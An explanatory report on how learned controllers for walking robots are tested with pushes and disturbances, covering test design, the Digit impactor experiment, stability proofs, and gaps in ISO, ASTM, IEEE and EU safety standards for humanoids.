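# Adversarial and Disturbance Testing for the Safety Certification of Learned Robot Controllers

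## What is tested when a learned robot controller is tested for safety?

Adversarial and disturbance testing means pushing a robot, abruptly changing its instructions or putting obstacles in its way, and recording whether it recovers, falls or collides. It matters most for robots that run on a learned controller, which is software, usually a neural network, that was trained to turn sensor readings into motor commands instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The test results are evidence for deciding whether the robot may work near people. Legged robots are a hard case because a robot on two legs must keep moving its feet correctly just to stay upright.

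### What a learned controller does

A learned robot controller maps readings to actions, and roboticists call this mapping a policy. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) uses a simulated G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The network sets target positions for twelve leg joints and three waist joints fifty times a second, while the other fourteen joints hold fixed positions. A simple local loop at each joint drives the motor towards its target. The walking controller in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) takes in 47 numbers about the robot's body and can also output target joint positions.

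*Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) compares a classical model-predictive controller with a learned controller on the same robot. The classical controller solves an optimisation problem 500 times a second, while the learned one runs a neural network 50 times a second, taking 3.2 milliseconds per pass. An engineer can read the classical controller's model of the robot and the limits it respects. In the learned controller, the equivalent knowledge is in the network's weights, which are set by training. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes a recipe that trains a full humanoid walking policy, with random pushes during training, in that time on a single graphics card. Nobody wrote a rule that makes the robot step out with its left foot after a blow to the right shoulder, so a code reviewer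 can't check that behaviour by reading the code. Review still catches mistakes in the surrounding software, such as the sensor drivers and joint limits.

### Why stability proofs rarely reach it

An older approach, from control theory, is to prove that the system settles at a resting point by finding a Lyapunov function. This is a function V of the robot's state that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves, like the energy of a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If such a function exists over a region, the system settles from the states V covers there. According to *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (2025), deriving such criteria by hand is difficult or impossible for controllers based on neural networks or reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

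Researchers therefore train a second network to serve as V and have a computer verify it over the whole region, since good behaviour at sampled points does not guarantee good behaviour between them. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) show in *Hyperlyve* that this check is co-NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known algorithm keeps the computing time manageable in all cases as the networks grow. Current work therefore deals with small systems. The Lyapunov benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is a drone that moves in two dimensions, with its physics modelled by a shallow neural network. For a SCARA arm, a common type of factory robot, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that verifying the decrease condition alone took more than twelve hours on an ordinary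 processor and about five to ten hours on a graphics processor.

Faster tools will extend those limits, but size is not the only problem. Yarbrough and colleagues assume that motion varies smoothly and that there is a single resting point. Each footfall of a walking robot is a collision that changes its velocities abruptly, and a robot that steps in place never comes to rest. Some researchers have still extended formal methods to legged robots. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, object that any such proof concerns a model of the robot. If the model is accurate enough, they argue, the designer could have used it to build a provably safe robot and would need no separate check; if it is not, a second inaccurate model doesn't help. This argument is slightly too simple, because a proof can allow for a bounded error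 in the model. But someone then has to establish that bound by testing the physical robot.

### One push, in the vocabulary of testing

In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) tested three controllers on the same humanoid robot, Digit. While the robot stepped in place, a ram driven by compressed air struck it from the front, 36 times in total. One controller was partly learned, with a trained network setting movement targets and a classical controller tracking them.

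The *state* is the list of quantities that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment: the position, speed and tilt of Digit's torso, for instance. The *test action* is what the tester does, in this case a blow of a given momentum. Whatever the tester neither sets nor holds constant counts as uncertainty, including joint friction, sensor noise and delays in the controller. The experimenters also left the phase of the step to chance, because they thought it unfair to make a robot take the blow at one particular point in its stride. In symbols,

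s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t); ω(t)),

where s is the state, u the test action, ω the uncertainty, and f whatever the robot, its controller and physics jointly do from one moment to the next. A *scenario run* is one pass through this process: a starting state, a sequence of test actions and the recorded behaviour. Because of ω, two runs with the same start and the same push can end differently.

The *operational state space* is the set of states in which the tester examines the robot's safety. For Digit it was little more than one condition, stepping in place near a fixed point. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) describes a related simulation with a wider range of conditions. The two-legged robot Cassie was pushed at walking speeds from 0.2 m/s backwards to 0.8 m/s forwards, while slowing down,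 holding its speed or speeding up. The space leaves out sideways velocity, which therefore became part of the uncertainty. Manufacturers and regulators also use the term *operational design domain* for the smaller set of conditions in which the robot is supposed to be safe, such as steady walking at up to 1 m/s on flat ground. A test may check a domain that the manufacturer claims or find one that is not yet known.

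The *failure set* contains the states that count as failure. For the simulated Cassie, these were states in which any part of the robot other than its feet touched the ground. That definition would not have worked for Digit in the laboratory, because an overhead rail kept it from reaching the floor. The operator's observation and the motion records were used together to determine which blows had made it fall.

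Weng and colleagues reduce the design of a scenario-based test to four choices:

- **Starting states:** which states in the operational state space the runs begin from, and how the tester picks them.
- **Actions:** which pushes or other disturbances the tester applies, and by what rule.
- **Cost:** the score that each run receives.
- **Stopping rule:** the condition that ends the testing.

The simplest cost function records only whether the robot fell. That is enough for counting falls, but it doesn't help a search decide where to look next. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes graded cost functions that measure how near a run came to failure, for example by the closest distance between two vehicles. For Digit, the largest tilt of the torso would work the same way, and a search would then try more pushes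 like the ones that nearly toppled it. The Digit experimenters raised the air pressure step by step and moved on to the next controller after two consecutive falls, to spare the robot.

### The black-box setting

All of this treats f as a *black box*. Corso and colleagues define a black box as a system whose inner model the tester either does not know or finds too complex to reason about, so the tester can only supply inputs and observe the outputs. A large neural network is a black box in this sense even to the company that owns its weights. Outside testers also have a commercial reason to treat controllers this way, because a test that needs no disclosure can be used on any maker's robot. For example, one of Digit's three controllers came from its manufacturer, Agility Robotics, which had not disclosed how it worked.

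Weng and colleagues also use a much stronger version, in which the tester has no prior knowledge and every conceivable f is equally likely. They concede that real systems rarely fit it. For example, a tester knows before the first run that a car cannot take on an arbitrary acceleration. The strong version matters mainly for determining whether one search strategy can be best for all robots.

In the black-box setting, passing many tests does not prove that a controller is safe. A tester cannot even assume that a robot that withstood a hard blow will withstand a softer one. With the manufacturer's controller, Digit fell when the ram hit it at 3.89 m/s but recovered from a blow at 4.23 m/s.

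### Fixed pushes and reacting opponents

In an open-loop test, the tester decides on the pushes before the run begins. In the Cassie simulation, a force of constant size and direction acted on the torso for one second, stopped for one second and then returned, regardless of what the robot was doing.

A *test policy* instead chooses each action from the current state, u = π(s). Such a policy might push Digit only when one foot is in the air and the torso is already leaning. To test cars, Weng and colleagues trained a small neural network to drive the vehicle in front of the one under test, and rewarded it for rear-end collisions. Ten times a second, the network chose a speed and a lane manoeuvre from the states of both vehicles. A test policy can also imitate ordinary drivers or a crowd of pedestrians to test how the robot performs in normal use.

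A *disturbance benchmark* applies the same pushes, or the same reacting opponent, to every robot, whereas an *adversarial test* looks for disturbances that make a particular robot fail. Either test can use a fixed sequence of disturbances or ones that react to the robot. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) used both kinds of test in simulation. It first compared six safety filters, software layers meant to keep a humanoid from colliding with things, in one shared scene of fixed length with controlled random seeds, and then ran adversarial stress tests.

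A benchmark allows fair comparison between robots but can miss an important weakness. One of the simulated robots in the 2022 legged-robot study by Weng and colleagues withstood 100 trials of a 40-newton push along its direction of travel combined with 25 newtons from its left. When the 25 newtons came from the right, it fell in five trials out of ten. It would have scored perfectly on a benchmark that included sideways pushes only from the left. Industry has long used fixed lists of this kind as regression tests, which every new version of a product must pass, but Weng and colleagues consider them insufficient for machines that respond to their surroundings and behave partly at random. A further worry with learned controllers is that developers can train them on a published list, since their training often includes pushes anyway. An adversarial test would probably have found the weakness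 on the right, but its count of falls would be a poor basis for comparing this robot with another, which would have faced different pushes.

### What the test is for

The purpose of a test largely settles the four design choices, and a result that serves one purpose well may be worthless for another.

| Purpose | What the test needs | When it may stop | What a result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure (falsification) | Freedom to choose starts and pushes; preferably a graded cost | At the first failure, or after a set number | At least one failure exists |
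| Diagnosing a failure | Detailed records; repeat runs with one factor changed; if possible, access to the controller | When an explanation holds up in repeat runs | Why this robot failed |
| Ranking robots | Identical starts, pushes, cost and stopping rule for all | After the same programme for each | An order under that programme |
| Estimating a failure rate | The nominal distribution, meaning how often each situation occurs in actual use | At a number of runs fixed in advance, or by a rule built for repeated looks | A rate with a margin of error |
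| Supporting a certificate | A written claim, stated conditions and a pass criterion | As the test plan prescribes | That claim, under those conditions |

Falsification, the search for a failure, is the least demanding kind of test, because a single fall refutes the claim that a robot is safe in a given set of states. However, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that the search tends to converge on one failure and leave others unexplored. A variant looks for the most likely failure, which requires knowing how probable each disturbance is.

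Weng and colleagues separate diagnosis from safety evaluation, which maps where the robot is safe without explaining why. Under one learned controller, the simulated Cassie resisted pushes from the left better at 0.2 m/s and pushes from the right better at 0.4 m/s. To find out why, they let it walk undisturbed and found that it drifted slightly, by less than five centimetres in ten seconds, to the left at the lower speed and to the right at the higher. This drift is a plausible cause of the difference.

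It may not be possible to rank robots in a single order of safety. In the same study, Cassie and Digit had safe regions of similar size under comparable classical controllers, but opposite strengths in handling sudden acceleration and sudden braking. Which robot is safer therefore depends on the job.

A failure rate is hard to estimate because serious failures are rare and the nominal distribution is uncertain. Weng and colleagues cite an estimate that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles safely to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Importance sampling reduces the amount of testing needed by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for this, but the weights are only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. The stopping rule can also bias the estimate. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance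 Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) warn that the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold if the tester looks at the results to decide when to stop. Stopping after two consecutive falls was a sensible way to protect Digit, but because of this rule and the rise in pressure from blow to blow, the share of blows that made a controller fall does not estimate how often it would fall in use.

Writers in this field use the word "certificate" in several senses. A stability certificate is a mathematical object such as a Lyapunov function. The performance certificate of Chen and Weng is an interval that contains the robot's true average score with a stated confidence, such as 95 per cent. Anyone with the necessary data and skill can compute either. A commercial safety certificate is a document, typically issued by an independent body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions after it examines the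 product and its records. In some fields the manufacturer certifies its own product, as carmakers in the United States do against federal safety standards. The issuer certifies that a particular model, in a particular configuration, meets the requirements of a named standard, not that the robot will never fall. Retraining the network changes the certified configuration.

This system is immature for walking robots. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) connected a G1 humanoid to a chain of certified industrial safety equipment, including a light curtain and an emergency stop, to find where certification fails. In their conventional reference system, the certified response to an emergency is to cut the power. A humanoid that has to balance would collapse without power, so its safe response depends on the balancing software, which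 is the part they could not certify.

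## What do robot safety standards require, and what do they leave untested?

Certification of an ordinary factory robot depends very little on its main controller. The manufacturer adds a separate, much simpler safety system that can stop the robot whatever the controller does, and the certifier concentrates on that system. This works just as well for a neural network controller, as long as stopping makes the robot safe. Most of the gaps in the standards arise because a robot that has to balance can fall when it stops.

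### How certification works

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment, listing the ways the machine could hurt someone in normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse and estimating how severe and how likely each injury is. ISO 12100, the general machinery standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives an order for reducing these risks. The manufacturer first tries to remove the hazard through design, then adds guards and protective devices, and relies on warnings only for the risks that remain. For a welding arm, that might mean a lower top speed, then a fence with a light curtain across the opening (a row of light beams that detects when someone breaks one), and finally operator training.

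A *safety function* detects a dangerous situation and triggers an action that prevents harm, as when a light curtain stops a robot arm. ISO 13849-1 grades these functions by *performance level*, from a to e, based mainly on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed. That probability must be below one in a million at level d and below one in ten million at level e. The designer must also show how much redundancy the system has, what share of its own dangerous faults it detects, and whether a single cause could disable two redundant channels at once. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires level d for typical high-risk functions, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE.

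Ding and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a Siemens emergency stop. The button contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller that processes its signal contributes 5.0, and the two contactors (switches that cut the power) contribute 1.45. The total is about 7.4 per billion hours, or one dangerous failure in roughly 136 million hours, which is enough for level e. Engineers can add these figures because each part does one simple thing and has a known failure rate.

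The manufacturer then tests the finished machine, for instance by measuring its stopping time and simulating faults in the safety circuit. For an independent certificate, an outside body examines the risk assessment, the calculations and the test results. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in a press release that SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, had certified its MR-1 arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm works without a fence and slows down when its sensors detect something moving nearby. It has 47 safety functions, all at performance level d. The company advertises the arm's "Physical AI", but a performance level measures how reliably a safety function works, not how well the arm chooses its movements.

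### When stopping is itself a hazard

Machinery engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the halt. The Siemens example is a category 0 stop. For the G1 humanoid, Ding and colleagues replaced it with a command to stop walking and stand balanced under power. They tentatively compare this to category 1, but category 2 seems to fit at least as well, because the robot needs motor power to stay upright.

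The standards assume that a machine is safe once its power is off. Ding and colleagues call a humanoid's failure to fit this assumption the *fail-passive gap*. In their test cell, a radio link, an ordinary onboard computer with no safety rating, and the manufacturer's walking controller replaced the two contactors. Nobody has established a dangerous-failure rate for this chain. The engineers could therefore assess everything up to the point where the stop command left the safety controller, but they could not quantify how likely the robot was to carry it out safely.

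Braking harder does not always make a humanoid safer, because an abrupt halt can push the robot beyond what its balance controller can correct. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but if the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. Ding and colleagues measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the mechanical stop, compared with 11 milliseconds for the light curtain to respond. Their worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds appears to use the measured radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but their settings allow up to 192 milliseconds before the robot treats the link as lost. With that longer delay, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

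Stopping time determines how far from the robot the light curtain must be. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

S = K · T + C,

where K is the speed at which a person approaches (1.6 metres per second for walking), T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain responds. With T at 1.1 seconds, K · T alone comes to almost 1.8 metres, which is more than the width of the test cell (3 by 1.5 metres). The humanoid may also be walking towards the person. An engineer can therefore apply the standard formula correctly and still have no certified distance, because T depends on the uncertified walking controller.

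Ding and colleagues tested one kind of stop, triggered by a loss of communication. They interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and in all twelve trials the G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Their wider plan includes people crossing the light curtain while the robot walks or handles an object, but none of its eight scenarios includes a push. A robot that stops reliably when communication fails may still fall if someone bumps into it while it is stopping.

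### Three standards that a factory humanoid falls between

ISO named three existing standards in its proposal for a new one and explained why none of them is enough.

| Standard | Machines covered | What is missing for a factory humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and the installations built around them | The risks of a robot that moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that balance actively are outside its scope |
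| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | Industrial workplaces |

A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots will not fill the gap, because it also excludes robots that balance actively.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, which applies to robot arms, has more detailed requirements for safety functions and a new classification of robots and their applications. The revision also includes guidance on collaborative robots from an earlier document, ISO/TS 15066. Under that guidance, a robot can share space with people mainly by slowing down and stopping as they approach or by limiting the force of any contact.

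Prather and Keller argue that neither keeping a distance nor limiting contact force transfers easily to a humanoid. The distance must leave room for the robot to fall as well as to stop. Purely as an illustration, they sketch a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction of travel. The existing force limits were worked out for single arms, and nobody yet knows what they should be for a whole humanoid. The humanoids in the study group's survey average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, so a fall could injure someone even if the arms never press too hard.

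ISO 13482 comes closest to a stability requirement. Under it, manufacturers must minimise mechanical instability, such as overturning or falling, due to failure or reasonably foreseeable misuse. For testing, it refers to wheelchair standards, which do not cover machines that balance themselves or change their base of support by stepping.

ISO (2020) published a companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, with more specific test methods. Some tests have a mobile robot brake and accelerate on flat ground, turn and drive on slopes, climb and descend steps, and cross gaps. Others cover slippery surfaces, collisions, and stopping before an obstacle or a drop. The report's contents list includes no test in which someone pushes a walking robot to see whether it keeps its balance. The manufacturer also chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, so two robots assessed with the same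 report may have undergone different tests.

ISO advised users to apply these methods with care. When the report appeared, few people had tried them, and too few laboratories had the equipment for a formal round-robin trial, in which several laboratories run the same test and compare their results. Without such a trial, a manufacturer can't know whether a robot that passes in one laboratory would also pass in another.

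### ISO 25785-1, the draft for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which it defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes humanoids, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. A later Part 2 will cover installing them in a particular workplace.

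The standard applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it does not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, which would rule out a humanoid that someone steers remotely the whole time. Nor does it cover extreme climates or some dangerous loads, such as molten metal.

In June 2026, ISO listed the document at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun reviewing a draft. The draft still had to go through wider consultation and voting, final approval and publication, and no news of a later stage had appeared by early October. ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, according to ZDNet Korea's report of a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3. That schedule would put publication around May 2028.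 More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part.

Nothing public shows which stability or disturbance tests the standard will contain, if any. The published scope covers all significant hazards in intended use and foreseeable misuse, but it does not quantify a foreseeable shove or mention a push test. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), an article by a supplier that takes part in the working group, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Prather's slides *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (October 2025) describe the ISO group as focused on dynamic stability testing, which suggests that tests are at least under discussion.

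An outcome-based standard would suit learned controllers in one respect, because it would not require a particular kind of software. But a test laboratory can do little with a requirement such as "the robot shall remain stable under foreseeable disturbances" until someone specifies the disturbances. If the standard leaves that to each manufacturer's risk assessment, as the tests for personal care robots do, two humanoids could be certified after withstanding very different pushes.

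### Why a performance standard is not a safety standard

A performance standard specifies how a laboratory should measure something, such as the strongest push a robot can recover from. A safety standard sets out what a manufacturer must do to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Both can use the same test, but only the safety standard needs a pass mark justified in terms of injury. According to Prather's slides, ASTM, IEEE and the American standards institute NIST develop measurements, while ISO and its American counterpart ANSI develop safety rules.

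In July, ISO (2026) published ISO 18646-5, its first standard for measuring how legged robots move. It describes how to specify and evaluate the locomotion of service robots with two or more legs. Little information is available about the individual tests. A Russian-language article by the journalist Jin (2026), *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reports that they include stairs, slopes and obstacles. The article also mentions understanding tasks and making decisions, which seems inconsistent with a standard on locomotion.

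According to its stated scope, the final draft of ISO 18646-5 "is not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements" (ISO, 2026). It also does not specify which aspects of performance to test for a given type of robot. A manufacturer could therefore report excellent results under it without having shown that its robot is safe near people. NIST has proposed a similar kind of measurement in its *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a set of walking and handling tasks meant to represent the minimum physical abilities of a humanoid.

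The project closest to a standard push test is *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023), a work item that ASTM, an American standards organisation, opened in June 2023, citing the lack of a standard in this area. Its technical contact is Bowen Weng, whose team's study with a compressed-air ram was a step towards such a standard. Weng also chaired ASTM's new subcommittee on legged robots. In *ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots* (Robotics 24/7, 2023), he said that testing whether a robot falls under different disturbances would be a reasonable starting point for the subcommittee.

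Progress has been slow. In September 2025, ASTM's page for Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems listed this one proposal and no finished standards. The proposal's entry still showed no ballot in February 2026. ASTM has published more than twenty test methods for emergency-response robots, and laboratories regularly use them on four-legged robots. Prather and Keller think many of these methods would work for humanoids with some changes to their scale and difficulty.

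### What the IEEE group found about stability

The IEEE group's most important objection is that the failures-per-hour method leaves out falls that happen without a component failure. A humanoid may fall because a push was too strong or the floor too uneven, even when every motor, sensor and line of code works as designed. The chance of recovery also depends on what the robot was doing at that moment. Prather and Keller propose measuring success in carrying out a behaviour, and compare this with ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction.

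This seems right, but failure rates still matter. A balance controller needs both reliable hardware and the ability to withstand disturbances, and evidence of one can't replace evidence of the other. The group found no standard method for testing whether a balance function works well enough to serve as a safety function.

It therefore sketched six kinds of test. In the static balance test, the robot holds a pose on flat, sloping or uneven ground while testers push or pull it and record the largest force it withstands, its sway and its recovery time. The other five cover walking, carrying loads, handling objects, physical contact with people, and recovering from a fall. These are examples for future committees, and the report does not specify the force, the number of trials or a pass mark.

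The simplest way to turn these tests into a safety standard would be to set a threshold for each task. A robot for public spaces might have to withstand stronger disturbances than one that only trained staff approach, while a factory robot might need more accurate hands. Prather and Keller identify two weaknesses in this approach. There are more combinations of tasks, surfaces, loads and disturbances than anyone can write tests for, and nobody has shown that robots that do well in a fixed set of tests also do well in real work.

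They therefore want a second kind of evidence: a guarantee, such as a stability limit built into the controller, that the robot will behave safely in use under foreseeable disturbances. For a learned controller, such a guarantee has the same weakness as a stability proof, because it still depends on tests of the physical robot. Prather and Keller accept that complete stability is impossible and call for rules on how a robot should fall, for example away from nearby people.

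China is attempting a much broader set of standards. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported around the beginning of March 2026 that the country had presented a six-part national system, ranging from basic standards and computing to complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. More than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users had contributed. In August the industry ministry published a draft guideline for the system, open for consultation until 23 September. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading capabilities. Neither news report mentions a specific push test or a level of disturbance that a robot must withstand, so for now the system is mainly a plan for which standards to write.

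### Certifying a safety function or certifying the controller

For a fixed arm, a manufacturer can combine an uncertified learned controller with a certified safety function. The network controls how the arm picks up a part, and a separate system cuts the power if a person comes too close. A new version of the network might need a new risk assessment, for instance if it moves the arm differently, but nobody has to prove that every movement it commands is sensible.

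Some of the same protections can work for a walking robot. A fence that keeps people beyond the reach of a fall makes the balance controller less important to their safety, but also removes much of the reason for using a humanoid. A certified light curtain can reliably send a stop command, but once people share the robot's space, the balance controller has to carry out that command, so its behaviour becomes part of the safety function.

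Adding another learned system does not remove this dependence. Ding and colleagues discuss a neural network that predicts whether a humanoid can still reach a balanced stop and intervenes while it can. They think this could reduce the risk, but the network's predictions do not provide the failure rates that certification requires. For the same reason, they left their own laser-based obstacle stop out of the safety argument. It ran on the robot, and they had not established how reliable it was or whether it was independent of the other systems.

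European law makes a similar distinction. The EU Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Part A of its Annex I lists products that need assessment by an independent body, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also lists machinery with such systems built in, but only those systems need the assessment. The rule might cover a learned balance controller that has to bring a humanoid to a safe stop, but it would not cover a learned controller that only plans how a fenced arm picks up parts.

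The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a network with fixed weights stopped evolving when its training ended. That is the more natural reading, but the regulation's preamble also gives opacity and dependence on data as reasons for concern, and both remain after training. Until authorities or courts settle the point, a manufacturer can't be sure that fixed weights will exempt it from an independent assessment.

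Annex III also requires that the control systems of self-evolving or autonomous machinery not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that it be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. These duties are general, and the annex prescribes no disturbance test for walking robots. In Europe, technical standards usually supply such detail. Work on a European version of ISO 25785-1 began in January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, an entry from the German standards institute DIN. If ISO keeps to its schedule, the regulation will have applied for about sixteen months before the standard appears.

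## How can a push on a walking robot be made repeatable?

A standard can set a minimum push for humanoids only if two laboratories can deliver the same push. Developers have usually shoved, kicked or poked their robots with hockey sticks, dragged them with ropes, or hit them with thrown yoga balls or heavy swinging balls. *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) shows two of these methods as "The Kick Test" and "The Hockey Stick Test". Norton chairs ASTM's robotics committee, which is working on a replacement for such methods.

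A video of a robot surviving a kick doesn't show how hard the kick was. The person may also kick more gently when a robot looks unsteady, so two robots may not face the same test.

### What a test device has to do

In their study of the humanoid Digit, Weng and colleagues separate what the operator sets from the push that results. The operator chooses a setting a, such as an air pressure or the height from which a pendulum falls. The device turns that setting into a push,

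u = g(x, a; ω_g),

where u is the push, x is the part of the robot's state that affects the contact (the position of the torso, for instance), and ω_g is whatever varies in the device itself.

They want the device to be adaptive, repeatable and fair. An adaptive device can deliver suitable pushes to robots of many sizes and designs. A repeatable device adds no randomness of its own, so ω_g is empty, and a small change in its setting changes the push only slightly. A fair device delivers a push that depends on the device and its setting, not on the robot's build or controller.

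No real machine meets these definitions exactly. Every device's pushes vary somewhat, but the laboratory can at least measure the variation. Fairness is harder because the robot also affects the collision.

### Pendulums, drop towers and rams

The pendulum is the oldest of these devices. In the Charpy test, proposed in 1896, a hammer of known mass swings down from a set height and breaks a notched piece of metal to measure how much energy the metal absorbs. Apart from friction, the speed at impact depends only on the height of the fall, h: v = √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This makes a pendulum cheap and fairly repeatable. But the height needed grows with the square of the speed, so a blow at 4 m/s needs a drop of about 0.8 metres and one at 10 m/s needs more than five metres. Weng and colleagues also object that pendulums and swinging balls mostly suit small, stationary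 targets.

They see the same limits in drop towers, which let a weight fall straight down. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) used one to test padding for a 42-kilogram humanoid, dropping a 5-kilogram weight from one metre onto a sample with a force sensor underneath. The weight lands with a momentum of about 22 kg·m/s, comparable to the harder blows that Digit received. A drop tower suits padding because a sample can lie flat under the weight, but a balance test needs a horizontal blow.

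A *linear impactor* drives a ram along a straight line. Laboratories already use them to study injuries to car occupants and to test hockey helmets. The robot can stand in an open space with room to step back. The laboratory can change the ram's shaft and face or mount the machine on a moving platform. The impactor that struck Digit can reach about 10 m/s.

Weng and colleagues probably criticise the pendulum too harshly, because adding mass increases its momentum without a longer drop. *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024) describes a robot football contest in which a falling pendulum struck humanoids while they walked on the spot. The winning robot withstood a 5-kilogram pendulum pulled back 90 centimetres, and later two consecutive pushes from a 10-kilogram one pulled back 40 centimetres. The heavier pendulum weighed more than half as much as the robot. Digit also only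 stepped in place, so neither experiment shows how to hit a robot walking across a room.

### Thirty-six blows to Digit

The ram in the Digit experiment weighed 6.4 kilograms. Its face measured about 15 by 10 centimetres, with its centre 99 centimetres above the floor. Weng and colleagues found that the ram's peak speed varied linearly with air pressure between 1.5 and 4.4 m/s, with errors below 0.1 m/s. These speeds correspond to momenta of roughly 10 to 28 kg·m/s, with an error below 0.64 kg·m/s.

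The three controllers differed in design and in how the operator kept Digit near the ram.

| Controller | Design | How the operator kept Digit stepping in place | Blows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A rule-based planner chooses the steps and a second program tracks them | Set the desired speed to zero | 13 |
| Partly learned | A trained network sets movement targets and a classical program tracks them | Set the desired speed to zero | 9 |
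| Manufacturer's | Undisclosed | Kept giving small speed commands, because at zero it stops stepping | 14 |

One of Digit's cameras was near the point of impact, so the experimenters protected it by fixing a polyethylene foam block 5.4 centimetres thick to the robot and a second foam block to the ram. They left both in place for every blow and treated them as part of the robot. Foam generally lengthens the contact and lowers the peak force, so the results apply to a padded Digit. The safety line to the overhead rail was slack, so that it would catch the robot if it fell but not hold it up otherwise.

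The air pressure started at around 50 pounds per square inch for each controller and never went above 95. The partly learned controller reached the limit of two consecutive falls soonest, after nine blows.

The operator could set the ram's peak speed but not the exact position of the torso, which drifted and swayed as Digit stepped. On average, the ram reached its peak speed 0.045 seconds before contact. The gap was 0.018 seconds with the manufacturer's controller and 0.072 seconds with the classical one, so the speed at contact may have differed slightly from the calibrated peak, by an amount that varied with the controller.

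Weng and colleagues call the classical controller statistically the best, with a highest withstood momentum of 26.376 kg·m/s, equivalent to a ram speed of about 4.12 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with their report that the manufacturer's controller kept Digit upright after a blow at 4.23 m/s, or about 27.1 kg·m/s. "Best" therefore can't simply mean surviving the hardest blow, and they leave more rigorous statistics to future work.

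### Why specify momentum rather than force?

In simulations, researchers often define a push as a certain force applied for a certain time. With a physical ram, the tester can't set either one directly, because the force arises from the contact between ram and robot. The two are connected by

∫ F dt = m(v₁ − v₂),

where F is the contact force, m the mass of the ram, v₁ its speed just before contact and v₂ its speed just after, which is negative if the ram bounces back. The left-hand side is the *impulse*, the total momentum that the robot receives. Suppose a ram with a momentum of 26.4 kg·m/s stops dead on impact. If the contact lasts 20 milliseconds, the average force is about 1,320 newtons. If it lasts 50 milliseconds, the same blow averages about 530 newtons.

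The length of the contact depends partly on the robot. In the Digit tests, the ram slowed faster with the manufacturer's controller than with the classical one, especially in hard blows. Weng and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how each controller steps and reacts. If a test prescribed a peak force, a controller that softens blows would face a harder test, because the tester would have to hit the robot with more momentum to reach that force. Weng and colleagues conclude that the ram's momentum at impact is the fair measure.

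This is a good argument against force, but the ram's momentum before impact measures what the tester does, which may differ from what the robot receives. A ram that bounces back at a quarter of its original speed transfers 25 per cent more momentum than one that stops dead, and the bounce depends partly on the robot.

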